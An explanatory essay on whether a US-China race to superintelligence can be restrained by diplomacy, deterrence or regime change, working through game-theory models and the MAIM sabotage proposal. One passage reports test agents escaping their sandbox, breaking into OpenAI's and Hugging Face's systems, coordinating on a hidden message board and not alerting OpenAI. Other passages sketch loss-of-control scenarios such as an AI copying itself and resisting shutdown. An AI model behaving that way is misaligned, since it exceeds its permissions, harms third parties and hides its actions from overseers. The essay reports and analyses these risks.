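# Whether a race to superintelligence can be managed through diplomacy, deterrence or regime change

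## Why states might race to superintelligence, and three ways to restrain them

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see it as a source of economic and military strength. Many American officials and company heads call the contest a race, in which each country speeds up AI development for fear that the other will reach the goal first. That goal is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, including those that decide military and economic power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" to show how firmly the idea has taken hold in Washington.

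Many writers fear that nobody could control the first superintelligence built in such a race. They mostly propose to restrain the race in one of three ways: one state can reach an agreement with another, threaten it, or hope for (or bring about) a different government there.

### The basic terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin at designing weapons, running a company and negotiating a treaty. Writers often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an earlier milestone. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs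 most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

Recursive self-improvement could make the step from AGI to superintelligence a short one. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research faster. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of an early stage. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, though people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and build its successor entirely by itself, and wrote that it had not reached that point.

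The first state to build superintelligence might gain what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". For example, its AI might be able to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher a rival owns, leaving the rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempt. Much of the argument that states will race still depends on this concept because, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out, a race needs a finishing line. Nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, since a country that falls behind one year can catch up later.

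The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One example would be an AI that copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted every attempt to shut it down. Another might be governments gradually handing decisions to AI until no official can take them back, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes passively ceded control in its definition. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

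### How a precaution turns into a race

Many arms races arise from what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, which can occur even when neither side is an aggressor. Suppose American officials worry that China might build superintelligence first, so as a precaution they support bigger data centres and stop the sale of the best chips to Chinese firms. Officials in Beijing can see these measures but not the intention behind them, and even if they trusted the present American government, they would have no control over the next one. They respond by spending more on chips and becoming more secretive. This gives American analysts evidence for their original worry, and Washington speeds up again. After a few rounds, both countries have spent more and know less about each other, and neither is safer.

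AI makes the dilemma worse. Satellites can count missile silos, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, is hard to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so each side has to guess at the balance of power. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals may never catch up, which makes waiting for better information look reckless. Advocates of racing conclude that a state should speed up regardless of what its rival does. Game theorists have modelled this claim with mixed results.

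A 2024 recommendation shows how a race could start on little evidence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for offering no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz cites this criticism in a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, and warns that China might well have launched a matching programme if Congress had followed the advice.

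Two fears drive the argument, and they call for opposite policies. The first is that a rival will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea of a race, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake, because an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Anyone who fears that most will want to go faster. The second fear, which is a reason to go slower, is that an AI beyond human control would harm everyone, not just the country that built it.

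A government in the race seems able to reduce the risk of falling behind only by increasing the risk of losing control of its AI, and vice versa. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AGI is quicker to build than safe AGI, and that a race takes time, money and openness away from safety research. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Some advocates of racing reply that a large enough lead would ease both fears, since the leader could slow down near the end. But this requires the rival to do nothing while the lead grows, and if it acts instead, the two nuclear powers could go to war.

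### What could make a rival hold back

In diplomacy, a state offers to hold back if its rival does the same. This can work if both governments prefer a slower world, in which nobody dominates, to a fast one in which either might lose everything. The offer may be as small as sharing safety research, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see a model for this in the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Larger bargains, such as a pause or a treaty to halt development, need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Each party may also be tempted by breakout, a secret or open dash for advanced AI after agreeing to hold back. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*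 (2026), an essay on American strategy, concludes that mutual restraint would be fragile, given distrust, the difficulty of verification and the rewards of cheating. It may become more fragile over time. Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, and inspectors could then learn little by counting chips.

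Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The rival must know which act will bring punishment and believe the threat. It must also believe that it will be spared if it refrains, since otherwise it has no reason to refrain. The best-known such scheme for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

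People easily confuse deterrence with preventive attack, which a state makes to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage when no assault by that rival is imminent. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the usual example. Deterrence succeeds when no attack happens, and it requires the rival to know about the threat, whereas a preventive attack works best as a surprise. But under a scheme like MAIM, states threaten a preventive attack, and if the rival ignores the threat, they must decide whether to carry it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, above all where a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They add that American leaders risked nuclear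 war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at speed.

Regime change is the replacement of a state's system of government. If Americans fear a Chinese victory mostly because of what an authoritarian government would do with it, then a different government in Beijing would make defeat less frightening and perhaps make agreements easier to check. Regime change can happen in three very different ways. A people can change its own regime, as several nations in Eastern Europe did in 1989. A foreign state can do it covertly, as American and British intelligence services did in Iran in 1953 when they helped to overthrow the elected prime minister. Or a foreign army can do it by force, as in Iraq in 2003. Outsiders may hope for a change from within, but they cannot predict when it will happen. Covert action and invasion are hostile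 acts, and against a nuclear power they would risk the war that restraint is supposed to avoid.

Force has a poor record of achieving political change abroad. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States fought to change a regime or help its preferred side win, and calls all three wars failures, although the opponents were far weaker. That is too blunt for Iraq, where the invasion toppled Saddam Hussein within weeks, but American leaders did not get the outcome they wanted afterward. China is a much harder target. Rendall and colleagues read Aschenbrenner as assuming that a United States armed with superintelligence could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the regime at an acceptable cost, which they think "could be a tall order". A new government in Beijing also would not resolve the second fear, losing control of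 AI, since that can happen in a democracy too.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years the case for restraint rested on forecasts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, a policy he calls pacing. He cited two developments from that summer. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

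His second reason was an incident at OpenAI, a competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents (copies of a model that act on their own) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around those controls, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, running under reduced safeguards, did most of this.

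Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work, and about 1,200 of them made contact through a hidden message board. They used it to divide up the work, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to beat the test. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that nobody had asked them to attack a real company, but carried on. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

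OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It falls short of loss of control in the sense above, since the company stopped the test runs and quarantined the model, and Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But it is evidence that capable agents will sometimes act together against their instructions without telling anyone. The details deserve some caution, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. Axios reports that they saw only a narrow slice of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes of their own, to read the records. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast goes well beyond the evidence, and he heads Anthropic,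 which competes with OpenAI, though he also says that milder incidents of the same sort have happened there.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Americans who accept these dangers often still refuse to slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says people keep telling him that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot unless China does too, and China won't. He adds that these people tend to begin by saying they are not China experts.

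Many analysts doubt that the United States and China are in the same race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

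On the rival account, China is competing to *apply* AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander called this strategy "fast follow". The United States then had about ten times as much compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI) as China. Chinese planners, he wrote, expected to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then they would accept models a year or two behind the American ones and put them to work in factories, robots and drones sooner than the Americans could. Alexander infers that they do not believe in superintelligence, because a government that did would hardly accept such a gap so calmly. He names Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, as a notable exception. The account rests mostly on private conversations. Chinese models have since been catching up, as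 Rapley (2026) noted in September in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, but he still describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon.

It is harder to say why China is behaving this way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. More chips might change China's behavior if its leaders are making the best of a shortage, but will not if they have considered superintelligence and decided against pursuing it. The two cases look much the same from outside, and the question was still open in November 2026, when Liu and Widder (2026) were asking how real the race is in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

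Even if China is not racing, it may be unwilling to stop. Rapley expects Beijing to answer any American request for a slowdown by telling the Americans to slow their own systems, while China carries on. China could also start racing later. The strategy essay in Kritik Bakis lists three unknowns: China's intentions, whether superintelligence is achievable, and how easily a rival can copy a breakthrough. Even if copying is hard and China is holding back, the essay predicts that Beijing will switch to racing "overnight" once the United States has reached superintelligence.

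## Is racing in a state's own interest? What the game-theory models show

People who fear losing control of AI are often told, "If we don't build it, China will." According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, people who say this are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, even though both would prefer that neither had. If the AI race works like this, warning the two governments of the danger will do little good, because each could believe the warning and still race.

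Several researchers have tested whether racing is in a state's own interest by modelling what each state stands to gain and lose. They reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagree about whether a state that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises of the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence means and care above all about their own survival.

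If both premises are true, a race makes war more likely. Only a sudden leap in military power would be decisive, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. The leap would also have to be large enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and reject them all. A rival that doesn't grasp what superintelligence means isn't racing, so nobody needs to beat it. The leader would struggle to work in secret, because data centres, supply chains and power consumption are hard to hide. And if the rival holds off because it expects to win, the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

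A race also makes loss of control worse and more likely. An AI that can overwhelm the armed forces of a great power can presumably overwhelm those of its owner, and the rapid improvement needed for a sudden leap leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could stage a coup, because they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreigners. This is a particular problem for Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy.

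The argument is strong against anyone who firmly holds both premises. It is weaker against an official who gives superintelligence perhaps a one in four chance of being decisive and wants to be ahead just in case, because those lower odds reduce each of the dangers as well as the prize.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known in game theory as a stag hunt or an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race.

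Their own example shows how easily a state could end up racing anyway. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. Washington then faces a 10% chance of disaster if it builds and a 20% chance if it does not, so it builds. But if inspections convinced Washington that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%, building would become the more dangerous choice.

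### A worked example

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the payoffs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each state values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, mutual restraint at 60, and a catastrophe, which harms both states, at −200. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and suppose two racers are equally likely to win.

A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 100(1 − p) − 200p, or 100 − 300p. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 50(1 − p) − 200p, or 50 − 250p. A state that holds back while its rival races gains nothing and still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −200p.

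| What the two states do | Payoff at p = 10% | Payoff at p = 20% | Payoff if one racer brings a 20% risk and two bring 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 25 | 0 | −50 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −20 | −40 | −40 |

At a 10% risk, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 70 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 25 rather than −20 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 25 each, though each would get 60 if both held back. At a 20% risk, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back, which makes this an assurance game. The change occurs at a risk of 13.3%, where the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back, 100 − 300p, equals the 60 a state gets when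 both hold back.

In the last column, a second racer doubles the risk, perhaps because two hurried projects create two chances of an accident, or because competition makes both careless. Joining the race would then add more danger than the chance of winning is worth, so a state would be better off holding back whether or not its rival races, and would not need to trust its rival.

Restraint requires trust in the assurance game, but the amount varies widely. Katzke and Futerman argue that cooperation could survive far from perfect verification because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table swaps the last two, which would make restraint always best, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it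 sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. In the worked example, it would have to be 67% sure at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and 89% sure at a 15% risk, which is just above the level at which the game becomes an assurance game. Cooperation can therefore survive weak verification only if both governments think a race is very dangerous.

### Changing the payoffs one at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game, but in a different way. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. In it, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. They then adjust the payoffs in three steps.

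First they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping is unlikely to act on a warning.

The second step lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A state might need to be many generations ahead of its rivals to overpower them, and spies could steal its best models before it got that far. The third step raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperating states can work on safety together and run less risk of war.

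After the first step, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because 1 is more than 0. After the second, racing alone has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so a state still never does worse by racing. Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint only after the third step, which raises the rewards of cooperation. Those rewards are the hardest payoff to estimate, since no two states have yet cooperated on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If so, a mutual race could be worth less than holding back alone, as in the last column of the worked example, but they leave this possibility out of their numbers.

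They also decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic because holding back makes the rival less afraid, and so less likely to race, and the state can still bargain with the rival or threaten it. A threat of sabotage, for instance, lowers the rival's payoff from racing alone.

Rendall and colleagues, who include both of these authors, argue without a formal model that a race carries three risks: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI. A race might lead weaker states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and a government might be confident of winning a war because it did not know that a cyberattack had disabled its weapons. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Unlike the other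 two risks, losing control of AI is one that a state cannot escape by winning. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

They recommend that states share safety research even if they can agree on nothing else. This is sensible, but the worked example suggests that it could also start a race, because safer AI gives governments one less reason to hold back. If shared research cut the risk from 20% to 10%, two states that were going to race anyway would each get 25 instead of 0. But two states that had been holding back out of fear would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, and their payoffs might fall from 60 each to 25. Sharing research therefore looks useful during a race and more useful alongside an agreement, but it can't replace an agreement.

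### When a moratorium pays

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to answer this kind of objection with a formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, and Dung is again a co-author, so these three defences of restraint are less independent than they look.

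In the model, each of two states either pauses or races. A pause makes AI perfectly safe. Racing is faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, which means that its safety level, s, is 0.85. Four other quantities matter:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in chips, research and other resources.
- W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- C is the cost of catastrophe, where a safe victory is worth 1.
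- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the two are level and approaches 100% as the lead, Δ, grows. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, it wins 82% of the time against an equal rival.

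A state that wins with safety level s can expect s − (1 − s)C. A state that loses to a rival with that safety level can expect s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C. Each state weighs these two results by its chances of winning and losing, and chooses the strategy with the higher total. Writing q for the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing, the model gives two thresholds for the cost of catastrophe:

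- A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C is at least sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equally matched states, the formulas give these values:

| Assumptions | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which pausing is always best |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
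| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing cut to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

On the first set of assumptions, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face an assurance game, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, both pause without needing to trust each other (Safe Harmony). The worked example, with 100 for winning and −200 for catastrophe, has a ratio of 2 and would fall near the bottom of the Trust range.

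In the fourth world, Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses while its rival keeps racing. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms. By the same formulas, it will pause whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe passes about 1.4, because it expects to win even at the slower speed. The laggard can win only by cutting corners on safety, so it keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6.

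This implies that American measures to widen the lead over China, such as controls on chip exports, would make a pause easier for Washington to accept but less attractive to Beijing. A mutual pause would become possible only once the cost of catastrophe reached 3.6, compared with 1.6 for two equal states, but above that threshold it would not depend on trust.

Several features of the model favour restraint. It assumes that a pause removes all risk and that someone still goes on to build superintelligence safely, so a state that pauses loses speed but none of the eventual benefits. A ban that lasted for decades would be a much bigger sacrifice. The 15% figure is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of researchers. The typical estimate of the chance of extinction in those surveys was about 5%, but 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as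 bad as extinction. If the figure is 5% instead of 15%, states need to fear catastrophe nearly twice as much before a mutual pause becomes stable. The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, although in reality a state might take a large risk for a small gain in speed, or a small risk for a large gain.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move the world toward a stable pause. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several later set up AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable,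 but much weaker evidence of what American and Chinese leaders believe, which is what matters in the model. Rendall and colleagues, writing five months after Roussel and colleagues, found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people wanted.

### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that fear of even the worst catastrophe will not stop a race. His model concerns AGI, which he assumes would let the winner dominate the loser completely.

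In Tan's model, two states are ready, or nearly ready, to deploy AGI. Whichever goes first pays an investment cost I and gains V if the AI turns out to be safe, which has probability π. The other gains nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer a loss of D. The first state can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from unsafe AI, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

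But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. He calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy AI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and a catastrophe means a loss of 200. States will rush to deploy AGI once it is worth 12.5, although deployment is not worth the risk until AGI is worth 62.5. If AGI is worth 50, a state can expect −10 from going first and −40 from letting its rival go first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, states would still rush at 12.5, but deployment would not be worth the risk until AGI was worth 512.5, so the suicide region between those two values would be larger.

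Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive. The more destructive the weapons, the more a state has to lose by attacking. In an AGI race, according to an article on the suicide region published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition" that both sides face whatever they do.

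A government that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's will see going first as a way to protect the world, and the more it fears catastrophe, the more it will hurry. Tan therefore expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to the danger, to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this. After the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI called a warning shot, Amodei asked for a slower pace, but Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration still cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

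Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make every developer deposit a large sum, which it forfeits if it deploys AI without an independent safety certificate. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin. He concedes that nobody could pay that, though a smaller deposit would help. The second is for the winner to promise the loser a share of the benefits, which would have to be about 44% with the invented numbers above. Neither remedy fits easily with the model's own assumptions. A state that had gained complete dominance could break its promise to share, and there is no authority above the United States and China to collect a deposit from them.

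### What divides the two sides

The worked example shows the cancellation effect. If the rival is certain to race, a state can expect 50(1 − p) − 200p by racing and −200p by holding back. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 50(1 − p), even if a catastrophe means a loss of 2,000 instead of 200. The size of that loss matters only when the rival might hold back, because there is no danger if both states do.

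Tan assumes that this possibility has gone, that the race is under way, that the rival will accelerate regardless, and that a state gains no safety by waiting. In the models where restraint is possible, both states choose before either has committed to racing. One such model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the American research organisation RAND. According to Tan, they find that cooperation becomes stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), another RAND author, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks which accumulate as AI develops could also create conditions for cooperation.

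Even when the rival is already racing, the cancellation is exact only if holding back does nothing to lower the risk. In the moratorium model, holding back lowers it slightly. The risk of catastrophe is 15% when two equal states race, and about 12% if one of them pauses, because the state that pauses is more careful and sometimes wins anyway. This reduction makes a one-sided pause worthwhile if a catastrophe is bad enough, which is where the threshold of 8.9 comes from. In the worked example, staying out halves the risk from 40% to 20%, and there is no longer a case for racing.

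Tan's model leaves more room for restraint than his conclusion suggests. In it, the chance that AI is safe rises with the time spent on research, so both states would gain if both waited. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that the leader's rival was far from deploying AGI, the leader would stop rushing and weigh the danger properly. But he worries that monitoring would later show the laggard that the leader was about to finish, and that the laggard would then deploy whatever it had.

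So the disagreement is more about how far the race has gone than about mathematics. If China is mainly competing to apply AI, as many analysts believe, each government can still hope to influence the other's choice, and the assurance game describes their position better than the suicide region does. That could change quickly if one of them appeared to be months away from superintelligence.

### What the models leave out

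None of these models can show what a leader believes about the risk, and the result may depend on whichever leader is less worried. Suppose that in the worked example one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. For the first, racing is always the better choice. The second would hold back if it could expect its rival to do the same, but it can't, so it races too. Persuading only one government of the danger would therefore not prevent the race. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which government was which, because a leader who planned to race would have reason to sound worried if that made the rival slow down.

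The models also treat each state as a single person. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may make choices that help the campaign more than the country. People who would control the winning AI, or who own shares in the company that built it, may also value winning more than other citizens do. If a rival was holding back, a leader who valued winning at 150 instead of 100 would race at any risk up to about 26%, nearly twice the 13.3% at which the country as a whole should stop.

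Finally, the race has more than two players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, although few of those could afford to compete today. Tan says the cancellation effect survives however many states take part. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a pause harder to sustain. If a state needs to be 67% sure that all its rivals are holding back, it must be about 82% sure of each one when there are two independent rivals, and about 96% sure of each when there are nine. Roussel and colleagues concede that their game is played only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond, which greatly affects how long a pause could last.

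## Deterrence by sabotage: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

Governments that can watch each other's AI projects can also attack them. The game-theory models mostly let a state choose between racing and holding back, but a state that has fallen behind could also sabotage its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn this option into a strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

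### Why a rival would not sit still

If the United States came close to superintelligence well before China, Beijing would fear both American dominance and an American loss of control. It would therefore have reason to stop the project even if it trusted American engineers to keep control, and Washington would have the same reason if China were ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance, and that each state will hesitate to start such a project because it expects sabotage.

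"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the most dangerous moment would be an "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement by a whole population of AIs. Its example is an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of research would take a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed.

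The leader would struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise spending to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat. On this view MAIM needs no treaty, because the superpowers are already in the position it describes and only have to recognise it.

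### The ladder of sabotage and the rules around it

The proposal arranges hostile acts on an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage. If it doesn't like what it finds, it moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber weapons so that such strikes remain unnecessary.

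Left alone, such a standoff could easily turn into a war, so they propose several rules:

- Governments should tell each other in advance what the rungs of the ladder are, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.
- Neither side should fortify its data centres. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.
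- Each side should let the other inspect its facilities, so that a data centre that merely runs a chatbot doesn't become a target. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. It can only restrain governments that weigh costs and benefits, so the second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Officials would track chips much as they track enriched uranium. The third part, competitiveness, includes making chips and drones at home, so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not cut off the supply. Nonproliferation and MAIM are in tension over computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues advise securing models against well-financed terrorist groups, which is a lower standard than keeping out the most capable states. The lower standard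 suits MAIM, which requires that foreign agencies be able to check on a laboratory and disable it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not envision the standoff lasting for decades. The standoff is meant to buy time for inspections and better relations, after which states would jointly supervise a slow recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, and share the benefits. The paper would accept only a very small risk, and cites Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who would tolerate a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

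### How far the nuclear comparison goes

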